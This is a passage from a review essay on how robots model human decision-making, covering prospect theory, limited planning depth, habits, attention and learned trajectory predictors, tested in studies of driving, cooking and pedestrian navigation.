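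In many cases, the robot did much better than the Boltzmann robot even when its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when its model had the wrong kind of short-sightedness, assuming that a person discounted the future steeply when they actually looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

To model bias, a designer doesn't need a complete theory of human psychology, only a good guess about which error matters most in the task. In an unfamiliar building, for example, visitors probably overlook routes, while drivers in fast traffic may look only a few seconds ahead. The robot can then model that error roughly and treat any other errors as Boltzmann noise.

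But outperforming a badly matched Boltzmann model is a modest achievement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot needs a precise model to gain the extra information in biased behaviour. Their simulated people also had only one bias each, whereas real people have several at once, and a guess about the main one may be wrong. Later theorems address how much harm a slightly wrong model can do.

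### People facing risk

Risk is where roboticists have most often tested a specific bias on real people. Given a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's prospect theory explains such choices by changing both rewards and probabilities. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots the following version:

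v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses

w(p) = pᵍ ÷ (pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ)^(1/g)

When a and b are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses matter more than equal gains. When g is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With several possible outcomes, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities. The robot puts the resulting values into the Boltzmann formula in place of expected rewards.

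In the first study, 30 online participants imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, but stopping would make them late, and they would be fined for that too. The chance that the light would turn red was 5% or 95%. Most people stopped in both cases, although driving on was better on average at 5%. The Boltzmann model cannot fit the result at 5%, because with two options it never gives the better one a probability below one half.

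Kwon and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. Prospect theory scored −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3. All of prospect theory's advantage came from the 5% condition, and the two models did about equally well in the 95% condition. When the expected rewards were far apart, people chose the better option 93% of the time, so a robot needs a model of risk mainly for close decisions.

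The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people asked online preferred the stable tower. Prospect theory again fitted better, at −8.7 against −1.3.

Ten people then built towers with the real arm, and they chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted that they would build the unstable one and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both). They also felt that the work was more efficient, but their preference for this robot was not quite statistically significant (p < 0.07).

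These studies show that a model of risk can improve teamwork, but prospect theory did not predict the cup choices in advance. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (a = 0.88 and g = 0.61 for gains), a 20% chance counts as 26%. The unstable tower then has a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the theory predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, which most people rejected. A model with the right type of bias can therefore predict the wrong choice if the bias has the wrong strength. Kwon and colleagues got the right prediction by fitting the parameters to people's choices, but they scored both models on those same choices, which favours the model with more parameters.

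A smaller experiment provides a fairer comparison. Seventeen people played two maze games in which the rewards had a 5% chance of differing from the usual ones. The researchers fitted each model to one maze and tested it on the other, and prospect theory still predicted people's moves better (p < 0.05). In the test maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, while 15 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. Both choices fit the theory's claim that people give too much weight to small probabilities.

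### Learning rewards from people who dislike risk

Kwon and colleagues gave the robot the rewards and tested whether it could predict choices. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, instead tested whether a robot could learn the rewards. In their simulation, a robot moving among pedestrians could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene and recorded five features: distance from pedestrians, how far the robot made them deviate, progress, smoothness and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions by the range of results each might have.

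Some users judged an action by its average reward. Others followed prospect theory, either with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values or with values that made the bias stronger. A simple learner assumed that all users judged actions by average reward. A richer learner was not given the strength of the bias, and estimated the user's attitude to risk together with the reward weights.

If 1 of the 50 simulated runs ends in a collision, the chance of a collision is 2%. Under the researchers' weighting formula, with an exponent of 0.69 (Tversky and Kahneman's value for losses), a user treats that chance as about 8%. The simple learner assumes the user treats it as 2%, so it can explain the user's caution only by assuming that they mind collisions about four times as much as they do. This error might do little harm in similar scenes, but it would matter when the robot had to weigh a much more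 likely collision against a delay.

Tung and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and measured regret on new scenes. For users who followed prospect theory, the richer learner's regret fell steadily as it was given more comparisons, while the simple learner's stayed higher. The simple learner did best for users who judged by the average, because the richer one's extra parameters slowed its learning. The richer model is therefore worth using only if users distort risks roughly as prospect theory describes.

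### Real people with unknown biases

The obvious objection to this case is that its strongest results come from simulated people, and in the experiments by Chan and colleagues the robot already knew the simulated person's bias. Chan and colleagues had a good reason to use simulations, since researchers can neither choose a real person's biases nor look up their true reward function. But the simulations don't show that real people have these biases.

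Several studies show that people's attitudes to risk differ from the simple assumption that they choose the best average outcome. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) used about a minute of simulated driving from each of ten people. A model that allowed for different degrees of caution predicted their driving better than one based on average outcomes. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), Suresh, Taylor and colleagues asked 82 people to choose among paths through a shop where sick customers might cough on them. Nobody always chose the path with the best average outcome. Prospect theory deviated least from their choices, by 0.2 on average, compared with 0.4 for expected risk. But prospect theory's score was the best of three patterns of behaviour, one of which was expected risk, so it could not have scored worse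 than expected risk.

People also differ from one another. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people moved a robot's handle to a target while the robot either helped or pushed sideways. A screen showed the chance of a push, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Five people braced themselves almost regardless of the chance, and the other five weighed the effort against the risk. One participant explained, "I trust myself more than the robot". Those who weighed the risk tended to brace too rarely when the chance was 10%, whereas prospect theory in its usual form has people overreact to small chances. An ordinary statistical curve fitted the choices about as well as prospect theory did, and the theory's estimated parameters changed a lot depending on where the search for them started.

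Assuming the wrong bias can also do harm. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang tested this with 38 people who played seven pursuit games with a robot (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*). They made some people cautious by warning them of a likely, large penalty, and others bold by describing an unlikely, small one. When the robot assumed the opposite attitude, the team earned less and completed fewer tasks, and people trusted the robot less as the games went on. The study did not include a robot that assumed rational behaviour, so it doesn't show whether assuming the wrong bias is worse than assuming none.

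One remedy is for the robot to infer the bias during the interaction. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built a robot that adapts to a partner whose attitude to risk it doesn't know. It coordinated better than a robot that assumed a rational partner, though this was again tested only with simulated partners. A robot that learns a bias from behaviour also has to tell it apart from a preference.

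The newest evidence on limited foresight comes from real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model allowed each person's foresight to vary with the situation. On new episodes, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard model with unlimited foresight. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

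The two models nevertheless inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated training runs of a single model agreed about as closely. Ignoring short sight therefore seems to have changed the inferred rewards far less than the simulations by Chan and colleagues might suggest. However, Kim and colleagues compared the two sets of rewards only with each other, not with what the participants really wanted.

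## The case for modelling limits on planning and attention

A designer who models one bias has to guess which bias matters. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that even a long list of biases contains only what psychologists have found so far, and a robot will misread any mistake missing from the list. They recommend starting from the limited time, memory and attention people have for making decisions, since these limits may be a shared cause of many biases.

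This approach, called resource rationality, assumes that people decide in whatever way gives the best result once the effort of thinking is taken into account. Habits fit this description because repeating yesterday's route takes less planning than choosing a new one. So does passing on a false story unchecked, if checking takes attention the person would rather use elsewhere. Psychologists can also use this assumption to predict possible mistakes that nobody has listed yet, and then look for them.

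Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a robot needs to model people's limits on planning and attention to infer their preferences accurately. Many everyday problems are too hard to solve perfectly, so people use shortcuts, and a shortcut tends to fail in the same way each time. A robot that models these limits can allow for such failures instead of mistaking them for preferences, and can give more weight to decisions that a person has thought about for longer. The researchers base this argument on psychology and did not test it in an experiment of their own.

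Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the Boltzmann model ignores how hard an option is to find. The model gives two equally good routes the same probability even if one is obvious and the other winds through back corridors. But Ortega and Braun derived the same model from a cost of thinking, so the dispute is partly about which cost to assume.

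### Missing a distant option

Suppose an office worker gets a drink each day in one of two buildings. In the first, the coffee machine and the tea urn are both two turns from the desk. In the second, the urn is two turns away but the coffee machine is six turns away, though the distance is no greater. The worker takes coffee in the first building and tea in the second.

Two robots try to infer which drink the worker prefers. Both start by giving each drink a 0.5 probability of being the preferred one, assign a reward of 1 to the preferred drink and 0 to the other, and use a β of 3. One robot uses the Boltzmann model. The other adds one parameter to it, the planning depth, or the number of turns ahead that the worker considers. This robot starts with equal belief in depths of three and ten. In the second building, a worker who plans only three turns ahead never thinks of the coffee machine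 and takes tea regardless of preference.

| What the robot has seen | Belief in coffee, Boltzmann model | Belief in coffee, with planning depth |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee once in the first building | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, then tea once in the second | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| The same, then tea five times in the second | below 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Only tea, five times in the second | below 0.01 | 0.36 |

The Boltzmann robot treats the worker's first two choices as contradictory, and after the worker chooses tea more times, it infers that choosing coffee was a mistake. The other robot can explain all the choices by the worker's preference for coffee and short planning depth. It could then mention the coffee machine to the worker, much as Jacob and colleagues suggest giving a hint to someone in a maze.

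A robot can learn a worker's planning depth in one building and use it in the next, whereas a robot that models ignorance of one particular route has to start again with each new route. But to learn from planning depth, the robot needs a contrast between places. The last row of the table shows that if it watches only the second building, it remains unsure which drink the worker prefers, because a worker who plans three turns ahead takes tea there either way.

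### Inferring how long a person plans

Jacob and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They give each person, or group of people, a distribution over budgets, where a budget b is the number of steps for which the person runs some planning procedure. The probability of action a in state s is then

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | η) × P(a | s, θ, b)

where the sum runs over the possible budgets and η describes how often the person uses each one. The researchers choose the θ and η that make the observed actions most probable. The sum need not be slow to compute, because many planning procedures can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search 20 moves deep passes through every shallower search on the way, so the robot gets all 20 terms for about the price of the last.

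Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated travellers in a maze with five exits of different value. Each traveller looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their moves in new positions, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always looked 20 moves ahead. It also recovered the travellers' budgets almost perfectly. However, the travellers planned exactly as the model assumed. Jacob and colleagues also suspect that the remaining errors came from wrong estimates of what the exits were worth, so a robot may learn how far someone plans without learning what they want.

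The gains with real people were tiny. In a game with 46,994 recorded rounds, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget here was the number of steps of reasoning about how the listener would understand the words. When the researchers fitted budgets by players' skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When they fitted budgets by the difficulty of the round, it did worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

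In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examined. The model predicted 44.2% of real players' moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied how widely players searched instead of how long. The inferred budgets were still informative, as they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move.

### People who plan a little, act and plan again

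Someone who cannot plan a whole task in advance may plan the first part, carry it out and then plan the next. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a robot that models people as planning this way. In one of their examples, a player in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. The player uses their only key on the first door without collecting a second, and gets stuck. The robot still infers that the player wanted the blue gem.

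Their simulated person explores possible future states one at a time, choosing the next state x with probability proportional to exp(−f(x) ÷ γ), where f(x) is the cost of reaching x plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. The number of states explored before the person acts varies at random, averaging about 38 with the researchers' usual settings. The person then follows the partial plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens.

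The robot infers the goal as follows:

1. It creates a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.
2. When the person acts, it gives more weight to the hypotheses whose plans fit the action.
3. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it.
4. In a fuller version, it also replaces unlikely hypotheses with new ones.

The robot therefore never has to solve the whole task for every possible goal, as a Boltzmann robot normally does. The next table shows the share of simulated cases in which each robot ranked the true goal first three quarters of the way through, and the average computing time per step. The last column is for a Boltzmann robot that was given the person's path in advance and could concentrate its computation there.

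| Task and number of goals | Planning model | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model, path known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Keys and gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Computer intrusion (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The ordinary Boltzmann robot did no better than chance on two tasks, mainly because it could not finish its calculations. The Boltzmann robot that knew the path was more accurate than the planning model at this stage on all four tasks, although the planning model was more accurate early in the keys task, where it was right 74% of the time after a quarter of the path, against 44%. These results are stronger evidence that the planning model is practical than they are that people plan this way.

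Two small pilot studies involved real people. Eight observers watched ten paths through the maze and judged the goal as each path unfolded. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the planning model and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann robot that knew the path. Five other people then acted out 30 paths each. The planning model ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. The researchers reported those figures only for the planning model, so a Boltzmann robot might have done as well.

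### Routines and habits

People can also save effort by reusing routines. Cundy and Filan model this by applying the Boltzmann formula to routines. The robot sees only individual actions, so it has to add up the probabilities of all the sequences of routines that could have produced them.

In a simulation, a taxi driver had routines for reaching familiar squares of a small grid. A few squares carried no penalty for entering them, and a robot had to work out which ones, out of about 6.7 million possibilities. After five trips, a robot that took routines into account gave the right answer a probability of 0.55, even though it also had to infer the routines. A robot that ignored routines gave it less than 0.03.

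Cundy and Filan also used records of real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to another. The game assigns the target article, so the researchers knew each player's true goal. The model had to choose between the target and a random article equally far away. It was right 66% of the time when it included routines for reaching frequently visited articles, and 62% without them. A large set of about 150 routines fitted the players' data best.

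Laidlaw and Dragan's model, in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, allows for repeated mistakes without specifying their cause. It applies the Boltzmann formula to policies, where a policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following the policy π. The person chooses a policy once and keeps to it, so the robot can use each action to learn something about later ones.

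For example, suppose a person can walk to work by a short route with a reward of 1 or a long route with a reward of 0, and β is 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example has only two policies, each of which takes its favoured route 95% of the time. The predicted chance that the person takes the long route is 11% on the first day, 55% after one long trip and 91% after two. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model it is 5% every day, because each choice is independent of earlier trips.

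The same change makes a robot less easily convinced by repetition. In the coffee mug example, repeated long trips soon made a Boltzmann robot almost certain that the person wanted to protect the laptop. With the two policies just described, the robot gives this a probability of 0.89 after one long trip and 0.94 after five. The probability then stays there, since further trips may only repeat a habit.

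Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The model started with the game's reward and no human data, and adapted to each player during a recording of about three minutes. It predicted the player's next action nearly as well as a neural network trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than guessing. It improved when the researchers left out the many moments when players stood still, but remained the worst of the three.

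They tested teamwork only with a simulated partner they had trained to imitate people. Robots trained with the new model worked better with this partner than robots trained with the Boltzmann model. Remembering the partner's earlier actions made little difference, so the improvement does not seem to have come from adapting to the partner's habits.

### Attention, and reasoning about the robot

A person may plan well but leave something out of the plan. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who attend to only some of the objects around them. A driver attends to a set of objects C with probability proportional to

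exp[V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢnᵢ(C)]

V(C) is the reward the driver actually gets by planning as if only the objects in C existed, and |C| is the number of objects in C, which represents the effort of attending to them. A driver overtaking a car will usually notice that car and any car in the passing lane, but not one parked at the roadside, because noticing it takes effort and wouldn't change the plan. The last term represents habits of attention, where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of kind i in C and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing that kind. A driver from a warm region may have a negative λ for ice.

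The researchers simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model to the driver's behaviour. They gave the model the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, but no bonus could fully reproduce the driver's behaviour. The driver used two icy patches about equally, whereas the best-fitting model mostly used one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the destination.

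In a larger test with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well but biases about parked cars poorly. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually noticed parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias seldom showed. The method also worked in ten scenes of real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the robot knew the rewards and had to infer only the driver's attention, whereas a robot learning preferences would have to infer both.

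People may also limit how far they reason about the robot itself. In a level-k model, a person at each level makes the best response to a partner who reasons one level lower. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic person, who thinks about how a literal robot will react, is at one of the lowest levels. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, apply the idea to a person and a robot who move the same machine together. Their lowest-level person ignores the robot. The robot makes its best response to that person, the next-level person responds to that robot, and so on up to five human levels.

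While the machine moves, the robot compares its path with the path it would expect from each level of person. For each level k it keeps a running error, Eₖ, and updates it at short intervals:

new Eₖ = m × old Eₖ + latest error

The constant m, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the robot forgets. The robot then gives level k a probability proportional to exp(−cEₖ), where c sets how sharply the probability falls as the error Eₖ grows.

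In simulations with a two-jointed arm, the robot identified the person's main level in all three cases after a minute, but it gave that level a probability of only 0.30 to 0.36, when the true figures were 0.47 to 0.83. In a separate control problem, a robot that planned for all five levels, weighted by probability, had a 40% lower control cost than one that responded only to the most likely level, although the simulated person had to work about 4% harder. Both robots estimated the person's level in the same way, so the comparison does not show that a level-k model is better than a simpler one. No real people took part, and the robot knew the goal throughout.

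### Computation, parameters and flexibility

A model of limited planning can save computation, as the keys and gems task shows, but modelling other limits takes a lot of computation. The number of routine sequences that Cundy and Filan's robot must consider can grow exponentially. Laidlaw and Dragan trained their model on 50 million steps of simulated play for each kitchen before using it with a player. With 15 vehicles on a road, a driver could attend to 32,768 sets of them, so Banerjee and colleagues kept their traffic scenes manageable by letting each driver attend to only one vehicle.

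Two of these models are simple but make a better-chosen assumption. A planning depth adds one number to the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann policy distribution takes a lot of computation but has only two parameters, β and a number for how consistent people are. The models of routines, replanning, attention and strategic reasoning are rich, because designers must also specify details such as the available routines or the kinds of object a driver might overlook. Latent budgets fall in between, because they can replace β with a distribution over planning times, but designers still have to choose the planning procedure.

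That choice can greatly affect the replanning robot's accuracy. When simulated people in the block-spelling task judged their progress more crudely than the robot assumed, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, partly because such people behave more erratically. When people in the maze judged distances better than the robot assumed, its accuracy rose from 73% to 90%.

A flexible limit can also lead a robot to dismiss evidence. Suppose the office worker prefers tea, knows about both machines in the second building, and once took coffee in the first building by mistake. The Boltzmann robot corrects itself after a few cups of tea. The robot whose model includes a planning depth continues to assign a probability of at least 0.91 to the worker preferring coffee, however often the worker takes tea in the second building, because it attributes every cup to short planning.

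Keeping the planning depth fixed across situations limits such excuses, but resource rationality implies that people will plan further when more is at stake. If the depth can vary freely, the robot needs independent evidence of how hard the person was thinking, such as the time allowed for each move in chess. It also needs to observe choices that require little planning. For example, if the person chose tea twice in the first building, where both drinks are close, the probability the robot assigns to coffee would fall from 0.92 to 0.03.

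## Learned models of behaviour and the robot's own performance

A designer has to think of routines, planning depth and habits of attention before a robot can model them. A black-box model, usually a neural network, does not require this because it learns from recordings and assumes nothing about goals. If people tend to slow down at doorways, the network can learn to predict that even if nobody knows why they do it.

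Many robots can do their jobs without inferring what a person wants. A delivery robot already has a goal, so it has to predict where people will walk but not why. For such robots, researchers can judge a model of human behaviour by how well the robot does its task.

### Learning to cook with a human partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued for learning from data, using a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks earn 20 points for each three-onion soup they serve. A robot can learn the game by playing with copies of itself, which is called self-play, but it then expects its partner to act as it does. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play robots used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while their human partners filled the bottom one.

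Such false expectations do more harm in cooperation than in competition. If a robot plans for an opponent's best move and the opponent errs, the robot does better than it expected. In one of Carroll and colleagues' cooperative examples, a robot chooses a branch that is worth 8 points if its partner makes the best move. The partner makes the other move, and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

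The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a network that imitates human players, and the other half to train a second network that stood in for real people during testing. A robot then learned the game by playing with the first network. It scored much higher with the stand-in than robots that had learned by playing with copies of themselves.

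Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of robot. The robot trained with the imitation network did better than the self-play robots in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against ordinary self-play). The network predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the stand-in, but it was still useful. The robot that relied on the network did less well in the two kitchens where the network imitated people worst.

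The robot's performance also depended on how it used the network. Carroll and colleagues gave the same kind of imitation model to a planner that searched for the best sequence of actions. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but with the imperfect imitation model it got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

These results show that a robot does better with some model of people than by assuming its partner is like itself. They do not show that dropping goals from the model helped, because the study had no robot with a Boltzmann model. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution later predicted players of this game nearly as well as a network trained on recordings. Carroll and colleagues also conceded that sufficiently varied training might recover most of the performance lost through self-play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives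 this some support. In one kitchen, people scored higher with its robot cook, which had trained for a range of conventions, than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### Merging in front of another driver

The 2019 paper *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction) directly compares a reward-based model with black-box models. A simulated robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a simulated human driver is coming up from behind. The robot scores best by moving into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. If it lets the driver pass first, it loses time.

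The reward-based robot assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features: keeping clear of other cars, staying within a lane, making progress, driving smoothly and staying on the road. It learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning and predicts the driver's best response to each plan it considers. It also assumes, unrealistically, that the driver knows the robot's plan. The simulated driver behaved exactly as this model assumes, so the first experiment measured the advantage of having a perfect model of the driver.

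The black-box robots used a neural network to predict the driver's movements from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Such a network can represent how the robot influences the driver, but it has to learn this from data. A model-free robot had no model of the driver and learned by trial and error which of its actions worked well.

| Robot | Data about how the driver reacts | Result |
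|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | Recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed | Merged in front from the start and improved with data |
| Black-box | The same recordings | Never learned to merge in front |
| Black-box | The robot's own trips, collected as it learned | Never learned to merge in front |
| Black-box | Its own trips, plus trips by a robot that already knew how the driver would react | Matched the reward-based robot with about ten times as much data |
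| Model-free | Its own trial and error | Did far worse, even with several orders of magnitude more data |

The black-box robot that learned from its own trips kept collecting data that gave it no reason to change its forecast. It began with recordings of the driver alone on the road, so it did not expect the driver to react to it. It therefore let the driver pass and never saw the driver make room. To correct its forecast, it would have had to try a merge to which its model gave a low value. The fourth robot in the table overcame this problem only because the researchers supplied examples of successful merges. The tenfold saving in data is therefore relative to a black-box robot that had help a real one would usually lack, although Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of each other might sometimes provide such examples.

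The reward-based robot began with the same recordings of the driver alone. But its model already included a feature for avoiding other cars, and the weight on this feature was above zero after the initial training. The robot could therefore predict that a driver would brake for a merging car without having seen it happen. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fortunate start. If the weight had been zero and the later data had contained no sign of influence, the reward-based robot would have waited as well.

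### False predictions that helped

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the model's assumptions. Some drivers had blind spots, looked only one step ahead, or swerved whenever the robot turned slightly towards their lane. Others had weaker brakes and steering, or disliked having a car in their blind spot. One panicked and stopped when another car came up close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot.

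With little data, the reward-based robot did better than the black-box robots with every kind of driver. With more data, the black-box robots caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. The reward-based model's predictions were often wrong, but the robot still did well because some of the errors made up for a weakness in its planning, which looked only five steps ahead.

Suppose waiting is worth 0 points. If the robot merges in front of an aggressive driver, it loses 2 points over the next five steps because it has to squeeze in, but gains 6 points later because it has a clear road.

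| What the robot predicts | Value of merging over five steps, as the robot sees it | What it does | What it really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver will hardly slow down (true) | −2 | Waits | 0 |
| The driver will slow down a lot (false) | +1 | Merges | 4 |

The false prediction leads to the better result because the 6 points come after the robot's plan ends. If the robot could plan the whole trip, it would merge with the true prediction too. If the later gain were only 1 point, the false prediction would leave it with −1, and waiting would be better. Swamy and colleagues warn that wrong predictions could combine badly with short planning in other tasks, and they expect black-box models to perform better eventually if they have enough of the right data. A designer should not rely on such an error on a real road, where a driver who fails to slow down may hit the robot.

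The reward-based model also tended to transfer better. When the researchers trained both types of model on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the reward-based robot did better with the slower drivers, the aggressive driver and the driver with blind spots. The slower drivers made merging easier, and the reward-based robot still predicted that it could merge. The black-box network had not been trained on such slow driving, and its predictions became poor.

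All the drivers in this study were simulated. The researchers chose the task because influence mattered in it. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind a driver and tried to get them to move out of the way. Most wrong predictions also had the driver moving aside, so almost any prediction led to the right plan, and the choice of human model would have made little difference.

### Assuming that people keep walking as they are

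A much simpler model than either of these has predicted pedestrians' movements surprisingly well. The constant-velocity model assumes that a person will keep walking at their present speed and in the same direction. It does not represent the person's goals and has no parameters to learn from data. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared it with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each method predicted 4.8 seconds of walking from the preceding 3.2 seconds. The networks were trained on four places and tested on the fifth.

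Some networks predict many possible paths instead of one, and researchers usually score only the one of 20 that is closest to the path the person took. To compare fairly with these networks, Schöller and colleagues made 20 constant-velocity predictions with random changes of direction.

| Method | Number of guesses | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 m |
| RED (neural network) | 1 | 0.44 m |
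| SR-LSTM (neural network) | 1 | 0.45 m |
| Constant velocity with random turns | 20 | 0.28 m |
| Social GAN (neural network) | 20 | 0.32 m |
| SoPhie (neural network) | 20 | 0.54 m |

Social GAN was more accurate than constant velocity with random turns in three of the five places, but it was less accurate on average because it did badly in the other two.

In one of those two, outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the usual direction in the other recordings. Schöller and colleagues found that networks had learned the usual direction of travel and applied it where it was wrong. When the researchers described each movement relative to the last position and rotated the training paths at random, a basic network's error at the hotel fell from 1.59 to 0.30 metres. Its average error over all five places fell from 0.74 to 0.42 metres, close to that of the constant-velocity model.

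The extra information given to the networks was of little use. A network given only the person's latest movement was as accurate as one given the whole 3.2 seconds. Even adding the actual future paths of the 12 nearest people did not reduce the network's error. Most people in these recordings walked in nearly straight lines, and sudden turns were hard to predict from earlier steps.

Neural networks have since performed much better on the same benchmark. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports recent results, including tests on a separate set of recordings that none of the methods had trained on. All the methods in the next table make 20 guesses.

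| Method | Error on the benchmark | Error on unfamiliar recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity with random turns | 0.47 m | 16.3 pixels |
| EigenTrajectory (neural network, 2023) | 0.21 m | 14.5 pixels |
| MoFlow (neural network, 2025) | 0.20 m | 17.3 pixels |
| TrajEvo | 0.35 m | 12.2 pixels |

(The last column is for one of five training sets. The error of 0.47 metres is for the method that scored 0.28 in 2019, so figures from the two studies are not comparable.)

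On the benchmark, the best networks now have less than half the error of constant velocity. On unfamiliar recordings, EigenTrajectory's advantage shrinks to 11% and MoFlow does slightly worse than constant velocity. TrajEvo, which did best there, is a short program that a language model wrote by starting from simple rules such as constant velocity and repeatedly revising them against data. Half of its predictions are nearly straight paths based on the person's recent speed, and others add curves or avoid people nearby. It takes 0.65 milliseconds on one processor core, whereas the networks take 12 to 29 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

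A robot also cannot know which of 20 guesses is the closest, so Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) looked at single predicted paths in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*. They found that assuming constant velocity is a good approximation in most cases, though it misses some common behaviour. The robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) still uses this assumption to predict pedestrians' paths as straight lines.

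### Better forecasts and better navigation

A more accurate forecast helps a robot only if it changes what the robot does. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested this on a real robot that balances on a ball. The robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre space among people who walked normally, ignored it, or suddenly turned back. The researchers changed only the predictor and kept the same planner throughout.

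Social GAN with 20 guesses was more accurate than constant velocity in all three conditions. When people walked normally, for instance, its average error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 for constant velocity. But the researchers found no significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how long it took. They ran only 10 or 20 trials for each predictor in each condition, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Participants remarked informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with Social GAN. With a single guess, Social GAN was less accurate than constant velocity in two of the three conditions.

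One possible reason for the result is that people in a small space react to the robot. Social GAN predicts the movements of the people and the robot together, so when the robot departs from its predicted path, the forecasts for the people may no longer hold. The constant-velocity model ignores reactions. *Winding Through* (2021) connects this with the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot predicts that nobody will make way for it, finds every path blocked, and stops.

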